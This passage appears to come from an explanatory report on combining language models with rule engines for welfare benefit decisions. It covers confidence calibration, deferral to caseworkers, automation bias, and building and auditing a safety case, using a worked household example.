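Stronger models tend to do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models by the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always reporting 25% confidence. The models in both studies are no longer the strongest, and results on trivia and arithmetic are weak evidence of how models would handle payslips.

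*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the Singaporean bank OCBC, comes much closer to the payslip step. Two models read invoices and order forms, and the study measured how many fields software could accept without review if at most 10% of the accepted fields were wrong. Selecting fields by the models' own confidence signals cleared 0.1% to 7.0% of them. Asking a model five times and counting agreement was no better, because the model often gave the same wrong value every time. The share rose to between 49% and 72% when the study added outside evidence: whether the print was legible, whether the value stood where such documents usually show it, whether the amounts added up and whether a second model agreed. This supports the rule in the St. Gallen catalogue that confidence should never decide acceptance, although a 10% error rate is still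 far above the 2.5% limit for refusals.

Setting such a gate correctly is harder than it looks. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, used 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. The usual method is to pick a cut-off that keeps errors below a target, here 10%, on a sample of known cases. It failed in several ways:

- Errors cluster, because a badly printed receipt produces many of them. The fields were worth only about half as many independent ones.
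- When the same fields served both to train the confidence score and to choose the cut-off, 12.7% of accepted fields were wrong, and the gate missed its target in 95% of trials.
- When many fields shared the same score, the gate had to accept or reject all of them together, which could leave almost nothing to accept.

Training the score and choosing the cut-off on separate documents brought the average error down to 9.6%, with 31.8% of fields accepted, but nearly half the trials still exceeded 10%. Under the strictest guarantee, which counted documents instead of fields, the gate could accept only 6.0%. The receipts are hard, and automatic scoring counted only 49.0% of the model's fields as correct. That scoring was also too strict, since people who checked the accepted fields by hand found 1.3% wrong. An agency should therefore calibrate by household and have people establish the correct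 answers.

Recalibrating a gate may take only a modest number of local cases. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) suggests that about 165 samples were enough for a new kind of document. The paper's main result is 99.1% accuracy after people took over the least certain 20% of fields, compared with a base rate of 73.3%. That result deserves some caution, because the two figures can't describe the same fields. If 73.3% of all fields were correct, then no 80% of them could be more than 91.6% correct.

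Signals inside a model may be a better basis for the handoff than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Reading that information requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers often don't give.

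### Learning when to hand over

Selective prediction withholds the software's answer when it is likely to be wrong and leaves the case to a person. The idea goes back to Chow's rejection rule, under which a classifier abstains when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. The threshold p < q + H/E is the same rule with an allowance for the person's mistakes.

Learning to defer trains software to predict whether it or a caseworker will do better on each case. It might learn to keep typed payslips and pass on handwritten ones, even if it is equally unsure about both, because caseworkers read handwriting well. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes two practical difficulties. Experts have limited time, so deferring one case can delay another. The system may also learn the right answer only after a person reviews the case, so it learns nothing from errors in the cases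 it keeps. An agency can fix the second problem by also sending caseworkers a random sample of automatic decisions.

Most tests of selective prediction assume that when software withholds a prediction, people decide the case as they would have without the software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, using invented cases based on real patients with respiratory failure. On the conditions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction. When the software withheld the prediction and displayed "the model defers to you", they were right 55% of the time. With the prediction withheld, they also failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of decisions, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have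 taken the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent.

This was close to a best case for the technology, because the researchers knew the diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction. A caseworker who reads "The software could not establish that the son is temporarily absent" might likewise lean towards "no". Asking the caseworker a neutral question and showing the evidence for both answers would be safer.

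Software can also direct reviewers to a specific point in a case file. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated pre-payment checks on US food benefits. One design ranked cases by risk and had reviewers search the riskiest. Another combined the ranking with a language model that flagged discrepancies, such as a wage that differed from the payslip. Under the main assumptions, ranking alone cost about seven times as much as the combined design. Those assumptions include a model that flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, and no agency has yet shown that a model does this. No model can flag a job that the applicant never mentioned, so reviewers still have to check some files with no visible errors.

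### The household's four steps

| Step | Do rules fix the answer? | Independent check | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payslip | No | Payroll record, running total, the parents | The model if a check agrees, otherwise a caseworker who looks at that line |
| Judge the son's absence | Only in clear cases | None for the judgement itself | A published rule for a clear "yes", a caseworker for everything else |
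| Calculate the benefit | Yes | Cases with known results | The engine |
| Write the letter | The amount and outcome, but not the wording | Comparison with the engine's result | The model for the wording, with a caseworker reading every refusal |

The son's case needs the most care because an income of 2,360 makes his status decisive. The agency's lawyers could publish a rule that a student counts as temporarily absent if he lives in a hall of residence and comes home at least every second weekend. The model would extract these two facts with quotations, and the engine would answer "yes" if both conditions were met. Otherwise, it would pass the question on without answering "no". Unlike a 12-month limit that decides both "yes" and "no", this rule can't exclude a son whose arrangements the lawyers didn't foresee. It will let through a few students who have moved out, which is acceptable if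 a wrong grant does much less harm than a wrong refusal.

The caseworker should answer the question about the son before the engine runs, so as to judge his circumstances and not a finished refusal.

### Do reviewers correct wrong recommendations?

The threshold applies when reviewers decide from the file, with error rate q. In practice they often start from the software's draft, and the value of review then depends on c, the share of wrong drafts they correct. If they leave correct drafts alone, review saves c × p × E and costs H. When 6% of refusals are wrong, review saves more than it costs only if reviewers correct more than a quarter of the wrong ones, since 30 ÷ (0.06 × 2,000) is 0.25. When 3% are wrong, they have to correct more than half.

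Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, can push c below these levels. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits difficult questions about food benefits. On questions for which some participants saw a wrong chatbot suggestion, those who saw no suggestion were right 38% of the time. A wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own, it cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' opinion of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so they could check suggestions only against their own memory.

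Reviewers do much better when they can check the source. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. Half of them saw recommendations from GPT-4.1, each linked to quotations from the court filings. Their accuracy per legal requirement was about 5 percentage points higher than the other students', and they took 26% less time. They caught most, but not all, of the wrong recommendations.

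*Counting the Bandages* supports the same conclusion, though it appears to have used simulated reviewers. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 errors that got through were in reviews where they had not looked up such a line. Reviewers who heard that 3% of drafts were wrong, when the true figure was 30%, looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. Those who knew the true rate always looked something up. An agency that tells caseworkers its software is highly accurate may therefore weaken their review, especially if the accuracy figure is out of date.

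People tend to check less when checking takes extra work or time is short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction meant extra work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a small study of pathology, a measure of reliance on AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, while more experienced participants relied on it less. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and weaker ones. In a mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a long queue makes every minute more valuable, so reviewers check fewer drafts just when careful checking matters most.

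Automation bias is not universal, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and many of the positive results came from online workers with little reason to be careful. People also ignore good advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in courts, cites one experiment in which participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's.

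Reviewers also make mistakes without AI. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on each debt case. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for judgment and found six with defects that should have prevented approval, but the court had granted all 92. That is an error rate of at least 6.5%, so an agency shouldn't assume its own q is 1%.

*READY or Not* (2026) sensibly responds to this kind of uncertainty by treating human review as part of the system under test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions that give the review a chance of working. Reviewers must know they may override the software, have practised on cases where it was wrong, and see the relevant information when they decide. Overriding must also not hurt their careers, which it easily can if managers judge them by how many files they close.

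### Should the line move as models improve?

The formula implies that the handoff should move if the software makes fewer wrong refusals. If their share fell from 6% to 2%, below the 2.5% threshold, compulsory review would cost more than it saved. At 1.5%, reviewing the draft would cost more than it saved even if the reviewer caught every error. Review also makes families wait while the file is in a caseworker's queue.

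A person can even make the result worse. When 96% to 100% of the chatbot's suggestions were right, the caseworkers in Los Angeles answered only 76% of questions correctly. They would have done far better by accepting every suggestion, but they had no way of knowing that.

As language models improve, what they may settle without a caseworker is more likely to change than what the rule engine calculates. Handschuh and colleagues list six situations that call for combining a model with a rule engine. Three should become rarer with better models: long processes with many rules, answers that cover many objects, and work that has to be done by a weak model. The other three have little to do with a model's ability, so they are likely to remain reasons to keep the engine. Some decisions must come with a proof or an audit trail, some actions must never happen, and some rules change and need testing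 before they take effect.

An agency that moves the handoff needs new audits for each model version, because an upgrade can lower accuracy, as it did on PolicyBench. The agency also has to be able to move the handoff back, which is hard once it has laid off the caseworkers.

### Judgements that accuracy doesn't settle

Others argue that some judgements belong to people however accurate the software becomes. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, concludes that models should support caseworkers' decisions, not replace them, because models couldn't identify which case notes related to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. A better model might be able to do this, so the study's argument may not hold for future models.

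A more lasting argument is that p has no clear meaning when the right answer is in dispute. If the household's son has signed a two-year lease but comes home every weekend, two careful caseworkers may disagree about whether he is "temporarily absent". Until a tribunal rules, a test of the model measures its agreement with whoever wrote the answers. Someone has to choose between defensible readings, and the parents should be able to question that person and appeal the choice to a tribunal.

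The objection is that caseworkers choose inconsistently, and that a parent who gets four minutes with a tired official has hardly been heard. This is a good reason not to require a human signature on every step, but a weaker reason to automate the judgement about the son, because the agency can free up time by not having caseworkers recheck the engine's arithmetic. Rechecking 10,000 files at two minutes each would take about 333 hours. If 300 of those files depended on a question like the one about the son, and each took 40 minutes, caseworkers would need 200 hours.

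## How can a safety case for the combined system be built?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Once an agency has decided where the model hands over to the rule engine, it has to make this argument for the combined system. Separate test reports on the model and the engine aren't enough, because an engine that applies the rules correctly can still wrongly refuse a family if the model misreads a payslip. For the household benefit, the agency has to argue that few families get a wrong decision and justify its estimate of how many do.

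Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal ones to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore energy, military aircraft and car makers adopted them later, and some AI developers now include them in their safety policies. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) adds that an explicit argument became part of the safety case only in the 1970s. Before then, readers could see the test results but had to work out why they showed that the system was safe.

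### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "at most 0.3% of decisions are wrong because a document was misread". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as the results of an audit. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones.

Many engineers draw this as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) calls claims "goals" and draws them as rectangles. Circles refer to evidence, parallelograms describe how the argument splits a claim, and ovals marked "A" contain assumptions that the author doesn't try to prove. The top of the household's case might look like this in plain text:

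```
Goal        Software errors make at most 0.6% of benefit decisions wrong
Context     Households of two or three with wages, this year's rules,
            one named version of the model
Strategy    Argue separately over readings, encoded rules, execution,
            scope, human review and change
Assumption  These six parts cover every way software can cause a wrong decision
  Goal      Misread documents make at most 0.3% of decisions wrong
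  Evidence  Audit of randomly chosen files
```

The standard forbids loops, so a goal can't support itself. For example, an agency couldn't argue that the readings are right because the engine accepted them, and also that the engine accepts only right readings. The diagram makes it easier to see where to object to the argument, but, as the working group itself points out, it doesn't make the argument true.

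Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "defeater" for a reason why the argument might fail. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence is too weak to support the claim, for example that the audit included only typed payslips when many families send photographs. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim, such as forty families whose "semi-monthly" wage the model misread. The agency can show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same three options to a case about AI and cyberattacks, where the doubt is whether monitoring would detect every new attack within a day.

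Evidence also has to distinguish between a claim and its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend compares how likely the evidence would be in each situation:

```
weight = (P(evidence if claim is true) − P(evidence if claim is false))
       ÷ (P(evidence if claim is true) + P(evidence if claim is false))
```

If the agency offered 500 orderly traces, they would not be evidence that the model reads payslips correctly, because the engine produces an orderly trace whether the reading is right or wrong. The traces have a probability of 1 in both cases, so their weight is 0. Rereading 300 random files and finding no error would be far better evidence. That result has a probability of 74% if 0.1% of readings are wrong, but only 5% if 1% are wrong, which gives a weight of 0.88. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise people to estimate such probabilities as low, medium or high,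 which would be precise enough to reveal the problem with the traces.

### What existing standards require

The York researchers also wrote a method for machine learning, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Its six stages are setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the method produces.

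The most useful idea for the household is that the model's target error rate depends on the rest of the system. If misread documents may make at most 0.3% of decisions wrong, and other checks reliably catch 80% of material misreadings, the model may make a material misreading in up to 1.5% of cases. Without those checks, the model's limit would be 0.3%. Hawkins and colleagues also let designers take human oversight into account, provided they allow for automation bias.

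The method fits a commercial language model less well. It focuses on models that a team trains once on labelled examples, and two of its stages examine the training data and the training process. A benefits agency that uses a commercial model usually can't inspect either. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the provider may update the model outside the agency's control, so the version in use may no longer be the one that was tested. The agency therefore has to rely more on its own tests and on monitoring.

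England already requires this kind of work for health software under two standards. DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to the organisations that adopt their products, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. A manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. It must also keep a hazard log, which records each danger from its discovery to the measures against it. A hospital can ask for the manufacturer's safety case report. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, this report lists "transferred" controls, which the hospital must put in place itself.

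Transferred controls would matter just as much to a benefits agency. A supplier might claim that its system is safe as long as a caseworker rereads every doubtful payslip. If the agency has too few caseworkers to do that, the supplier's argument doesn't apply there. A consultation on the two English standards closed on 11 September 2026, so they may soon change.

### The household's case

The agency can give each of the six parts its own claim and ask what would most likely defeat it.

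| Part | Claim | Main evidence | Likeliest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | Misread documents make at most 0.3% of decisions wrong | Staff reread random files without seeing the model's answers | The sample has too few photographed or unusual payslips |
| Encoded rules | Wrong rules affect at most 0.1% | Legal review, boundary cases and a second encoding | Both encodings follow the same mistaken specification |
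| Execution | Every payment and letter matches the engine's result | Automatic comparison of all payments and letters with the engine's record | Other code alters a fact before the engine receives it |
| Scope | At most 0.2% of decisions are wrong because the rules don't fit the household | Staff look in random files for circumstances that have no field, such as refunded travel expenses | The auditors use a checklist with the same gaps as the engine |
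| Human review | Caseworkers correct the errors that the checks send them | Planted errors among their ordinary files | Caseworkers recognise the planted files, or check less when the queue grows |
| Change | The evidence describes the system now in use | Version records and retests | The provider replaces the model without notice |

Bloomfield and Rushby would ask whether these six claims together guarantee the top claim. The claims do so only if the list is complete, so the diagram includes completeness as an assumption. An agency can test this assumption by auditing final decisions from start to finish. If the auditors find a wrong decision that belongs in none of the six rows, the list needs another row.

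### Adding the errors

Suppose that 1.5% of cases contain a material reading error, and that checks catch 80% of these in time for a caseworker to correct them. The agency can then add what remains:

```
readings after checks = 1.5% × (1 − 0.80) = 0.3%
encoded rules                             = 0.1%
scope                                     = 0.2%
total                                     ≤ 0.6%, or 600 in 100,000 cases
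```

The total is an upper limit because a decision with both a reading error and a scope error counts twice. It is therefore safe to use even if errors tend to occur together. Multiplying the rates usually requires the errors to be independent, which is much harder to show.

The other three parts are not separate terms in the sum. The 80% already depends on caseworkers correcting the cases the checks send them. Execution can be counted as zero if software compares every payment with the engine's record and stops any that differ. Change has no rate because an unnoticed change would make the other figures unreliable.

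Caseworkers can also introduce errors into correct files. If the checks send them 5,000 correct files and they get 1% wrong, another 50 families receive a wrong decision. Caseworkers make these errors, not the software, but only because the checks sent them the files, so the agency should report them alongside the 600.

The 80% catch rate is probably the weakest figure. If the agency plants 100 reading errors and the checks catch 80, the true rate could plausibly be between 71% and 87%. At 71%, about 0.44% of decisions would still contain a reading error, and the total would rise to 0.74%.

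No calculation can settle whether 0.6% is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing a new system with the existing one, so an agency whose caseworkers get 1% of cases wrong might accept 0.6%. British safety regulation also uses the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner of a risk should keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering, the risk owner is responsible for accepting the risk that remains. At the agency, a named official should therefore sign to accept the 600 wrong decisions.

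### What the average hides

Suppose that 4,000 of the 100,000 households have a student living away from home, and that 400 of the 600 errors affect them. The claim of 0.6% is still true, but one in ten of these households gets a wrong decision, compared with about one in 500 of the others.

The agency therefore needs separate claims for any group whose files differ in ways that affect the software, such as families with an absent child, several employers or documents in another language. Refusals also need their own claim, for the same reason they need their own threshold.

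### How many clean cases does a claim need?

The rule in *Counting the Bandages*, about 3/t clean audits for an acceptable error rate t, follows from a short calculation. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no error in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives:

```
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p             ≈ 3 / n        (for small p)
```

If an audit of 500 cases finds no errors, the agency can claim an error rate of at most 0.6%. To claim 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 cases without an error. To make the same claim for families with an absent student, it needs another 3,000 error-free cases from that group. There are only 4,000 such families a year, so the agency would have to audit most of them. It may instead have to make a weaker claim and send more of these files to caseworkers.

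Since even a good system can easily fail a test that allows no errors, the agency may prefer a larger sample that allows a few:

| Errors found | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Cases needed for a 0.1% claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 7,800 |

The agency has to choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps auditing until the numbers look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

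Confidence also falls when the agency adds several limits together. If the limits for readings, rules and scope each hold with 95% confidence, each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all three hold is at least 85%. For 95% confidence in the total, the agency needs about 98.3% confidence in each limit, which raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.1.

These calculations require a sample that resembles real use and a reliable way to recognise wrong answers. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, believe that random testing can then support failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. A benefits agency will find it difficult to recognise wrong answers reliably. If its auditors miss a third of the errors, 3,000 cases with no errors found support an error-rate limit no lower than 0.15%. Two auditors who check each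 file separately and then discuss their differences would miss fewer errors, but at 20 minutes a file each, they would need 2,000 hours between them for the sample.

When auditors disagree about an open-textured term, the agency should count the case separately, because recording it as correct or wrong would make the figure look more certain than it is.

### When can an agency multiply the rates?

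Engineers often protect a dangerous system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, either the main protection system, which has about 100,000 lines of code, or a much simpler hard-wired system can shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby studied this kind of design after one of them helped assess the plant.

If each channel failed once in 1,000 demands, it would be tempting to multiply the rates and claim one failure in a million. But experiments with separately written programs show that they often fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this when one channel is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails at all. Let pA be the chance that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the chance that the simple channel B is imperfect:

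```
The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
Worst case: an imperfect B fails every time A does.
P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB
```

The last step works because any imperfection in B is permanent, so knowing about it doesn't change the probability that A will fail on this particular demand. Assessors also worry about mistakes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these. With a C of 1 in 100,000, a pA of 1 in 1,000 and a pB of 1 in 100, the limit is 2 failures in 100,000 demands.

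The two-channel result applies when a system is safe as long as either channel works, but the household's decision is right only if the model and the rule engine both work. A perfect engine that receives a monthly income of 2,556.67 will still refuse the family. If the model has a 1.5% error rate and the engine has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the rates add up to 2.5%, or 2,500 wrong decisions in 100,000. The engine looks like an ideal channel B because it is simple and a prover can check parts of it, but an agency that treated it as one would multiply the rates and wrongly claim 0.015%, or 15 in 100,000.

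An independent data match can make it valid again to multiply the failure probabilities. For example, a small program could also run the rule engine on the wage in the tax authority's payroll records, and send the file to a caseworker if the two results differ. The match must not depend on the model. If the program looks up the record by a tax number that the model read from the payslip, one misreading could affect both results.

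In this example, 1.2 percentage points of the 1.5% concern income, and the agency sees a 2% chance that the matching program is imperfect. The product is 0.024%. Three qualifications apply:

- The agency has to add C for shared causes, such as an employer who reports the same wrong wage on the payslip and to the tax authority. An encoding error affects both runs of the engine too, so its 0.1% stays in the total.
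- A program can be perfect while the record it uses is out of date. Littlewood and Rushby treat this kind of mismatch as a matter of reliability, because it varies from case to case. The agency would have to measure how often an old record happens to agree with a misreading.
- The remaining 0.3 percentage points concern the son, and no payroll record says whether he is "temporarily absent".

### Letting a simple component take over

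Aircraft designers use a related arrangement called run-time assurance. A complex component does the work while a simple, trusted monitor watches for unsafe behaviour. If the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the complex component and a simpler one takes over. Littlewood and Rushby cite aircraft guidelines under which a function that needs the highest assurance, level A, can use a main component at level C if its monitor is at level A. This arrangement is attractive for language models because nobody knows how to verify one to the highest level, but a team can examine every line of a small monitor.

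The paper describes two incidents that show how this arrangement can fail. In one, in February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge calculated the right pump commands but couldn't send them. A separate component also checked for low fuel, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. An agency would repeat this mistake if it let the language model decide whether to report a failed payroll match.

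In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 stalled and rolled so fast that a monitor classified the readings as faulty and triggered a reset. The pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but fast rolling was a poor sign of a data fault. Similarly, a benefits monitor that blocks any application showing a 50% drop in income would block many families in which someone has just lost a job.

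Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties taken directly from the safety case. For the household, one such property is "no family gets a refusal for excess income if its payroll record is below the limit". The monitor can check this without interpreting payslips.

The agency also needs a safe fallback for when the monitor raises an alarm. If a family already receives the benefit, a simple program could keep paying last month's amount until a caseworker reviews the file. A new applicant has no earlier amount, so the family has to wait. If the monitor stops 3,000 of 100,000 new applications and 1,200 of them contain a real error, the other 1,800 families wait unnecessarily. The agency should count this delay as a harm caused by the monitor, just as aircraft designers count false alarms.

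### What reopens the case

Feakins and colleagues criticise recent safety cases for advanced AI because many focus on whether a finished model passes its tests before release. An aircraft's safety case covers how engineers designed the aircraft as well as how it performed in tests, and they keep the case up to date until the aircraft leaves service. An agency therefore needs to decide in advance which events will reopen which parts of its own case.

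A new model version means re-examining the claim about readings. It also affects the 80%, since a better model may make fewer mistakes but more plausible ones, which are harder for checks and caseworkers to catch. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that evidence about a previous version may have no value for whatever has changed. Hawkins and colleagues repeat the deployment stage for every update and describe shadow deployment, in which the new system runs on real cases while the old system's decisions still take effect.

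Shadow deployment lets the agency reuse some of its old evidence. Wherever both versions give the same result, the new one is wrong only if the old one was, so:

```
new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases where the versions
                                  differ and the new one is wrong
```

Suppose the versions differ in 60 of 3,000 cases, and staff find that the new one is wrong in 6 of these. Six errors in 3,000 cases support an upper limit of about 0.4% on the rate of errors the new version adds. If the old version's error rate was at most 1.5%, the new one's is at most 1.9%, and staff had to read only 60 files. The 1.9% limit is cautious because the new version may also have corrected many old errors. The agency would need a fresh audit to show that.

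When a rule changes, the claim about the encoded rules must be reviewed. Simpson and colleagues point out that an agency can verify a set of encoded rules once and reuse it for any number of decisions, so the benefit of careful checking lasts until the law changes. If the income limit for two people rises from 2,000 to 2,100, the evidence about payslips is still valid. If the law starts to exclude overtime, the model has to extract a new fact, so the claim about the model's readings must be reviewed too.

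A change in who applies can raise the error rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose the model's material error rate is 0.2% for typed payslips and 5% for photographed ones. If photographs rise from 10% to 30% of all payslips, the average rate rises from 0.68% to 1.64%. A safety case that relies on the average rate therefore assumes a certain mix of documents, and Hawkins and colleagues call for monitoring such assumptions during operation. The agency could count document types each week and reopen the safety case when the mix moves outside the range it tested.

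### Audits and appeals

Once the system is running, the agency needs to keep checking its decisions. Suppose it rereads 250 random decisions a month and investigates whenever it finds at least five errors. If the true error rate is 0.6%, it would have a false alarm in about 2% of months. If a faulty update raised the rate to 3%, the agency would have about an 87% chance of detecting the problem within the first month. The auditors should include decisions that no check flagged, because these contain any errors the checks missed.

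Appeals cost the agency nothing extra to collect, but they give a distorted picture of its errors. Suppose the 600 wrong decisions consist of 400 refusals and 200 overpayments. If a fifth of the wrongly refused families appeal and 1% of the overpaid families report the mistake, the agency will learn of 80 wrong refusals but only 2 overpayments.

| | Wrong decisions | Errors the agency hears about |
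|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 400 | 80 |
| Overpayments | 200 | 2 |
| Total | 600 | 82 |

An agency that relied on appeals would conclude that 0.08% of its decisions were wrong and that overpayments hardly ever happened. Parents with little time or a poor command of the language are also less likely to appeal, so a group with many errors can produce few appeals. The number of appeals may even fall because a new letter makes refusals sound more final.

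Random audits give better estimates of error rates than appeals do, but appeals can reveal errors that the auditors didn't think of. For example, one well-argued appeal can show that the engine has no way to treat refunded travel expenses. The agency should then find and correct every past decision made in the same circumstances, which Australia failed to do in the Robodebt scheme.

### Do safety cases mislead the people who write them?

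People who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, so they may look for evidence in its favour and overlook evidence against it. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After one was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found the safety case riddled with errors. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, it took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

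In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", in which documents were long and obscure, outsourcing was routine, and the people who operated the aircraft had too little input. He had proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. The Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases as a method, according to Feakins and colleagues.

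According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of the method, also names confirmation bias as a central problem. Supporters of the method, including Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped write the York method, call the objection credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

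A benefits agency could easily repeat the Nimrod mistake by assuming that its system is safe anyway because the newest model scores 99% on a benchmark. Bloomfield and Rushby's main remedy is to search for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards. They also propose a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. For the household benefit, the agency could pay a welfare-rights organisation to argue that the system wrongly refuses more than 1% of families with an absent student, and give it access to the files, the rules and the audit results. Because it represents refused families, the organisation has a reason to look for errors where the agency's staff might not.

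Language models could help with the search. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that safety cases often run to several hundred pages and that people still review them mostly by hand. It proposes that models check them against set criteria, with a person involved. The agency should preferably use a different model from the one that reads its payslips, and it shouldn't treat a lack of objections as evidence of safety.

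An agency should also be careful about reducing the whole argument to a single confidence figure. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that existing methods for calculating such a figure give trustworthy results. The 95% in the sampling formula has a narrower meaning. It allows for chance in choosing the cases, but not for errors that auditors missed or for a seventh kind of error missing from the table.

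Habli and colleagues themselves ask whether safety cases are worth the effort, and the question remains open. An agency would have to do much of the work described here anyway, since it can't place the handoff sensibly without measuring its errors. Writing the argument takes additional work, but it gives a tribunal or a refused family's lawyer a specific claim to challenge, provided the agency publishes the case, including the defeaters it decided to tolerate.
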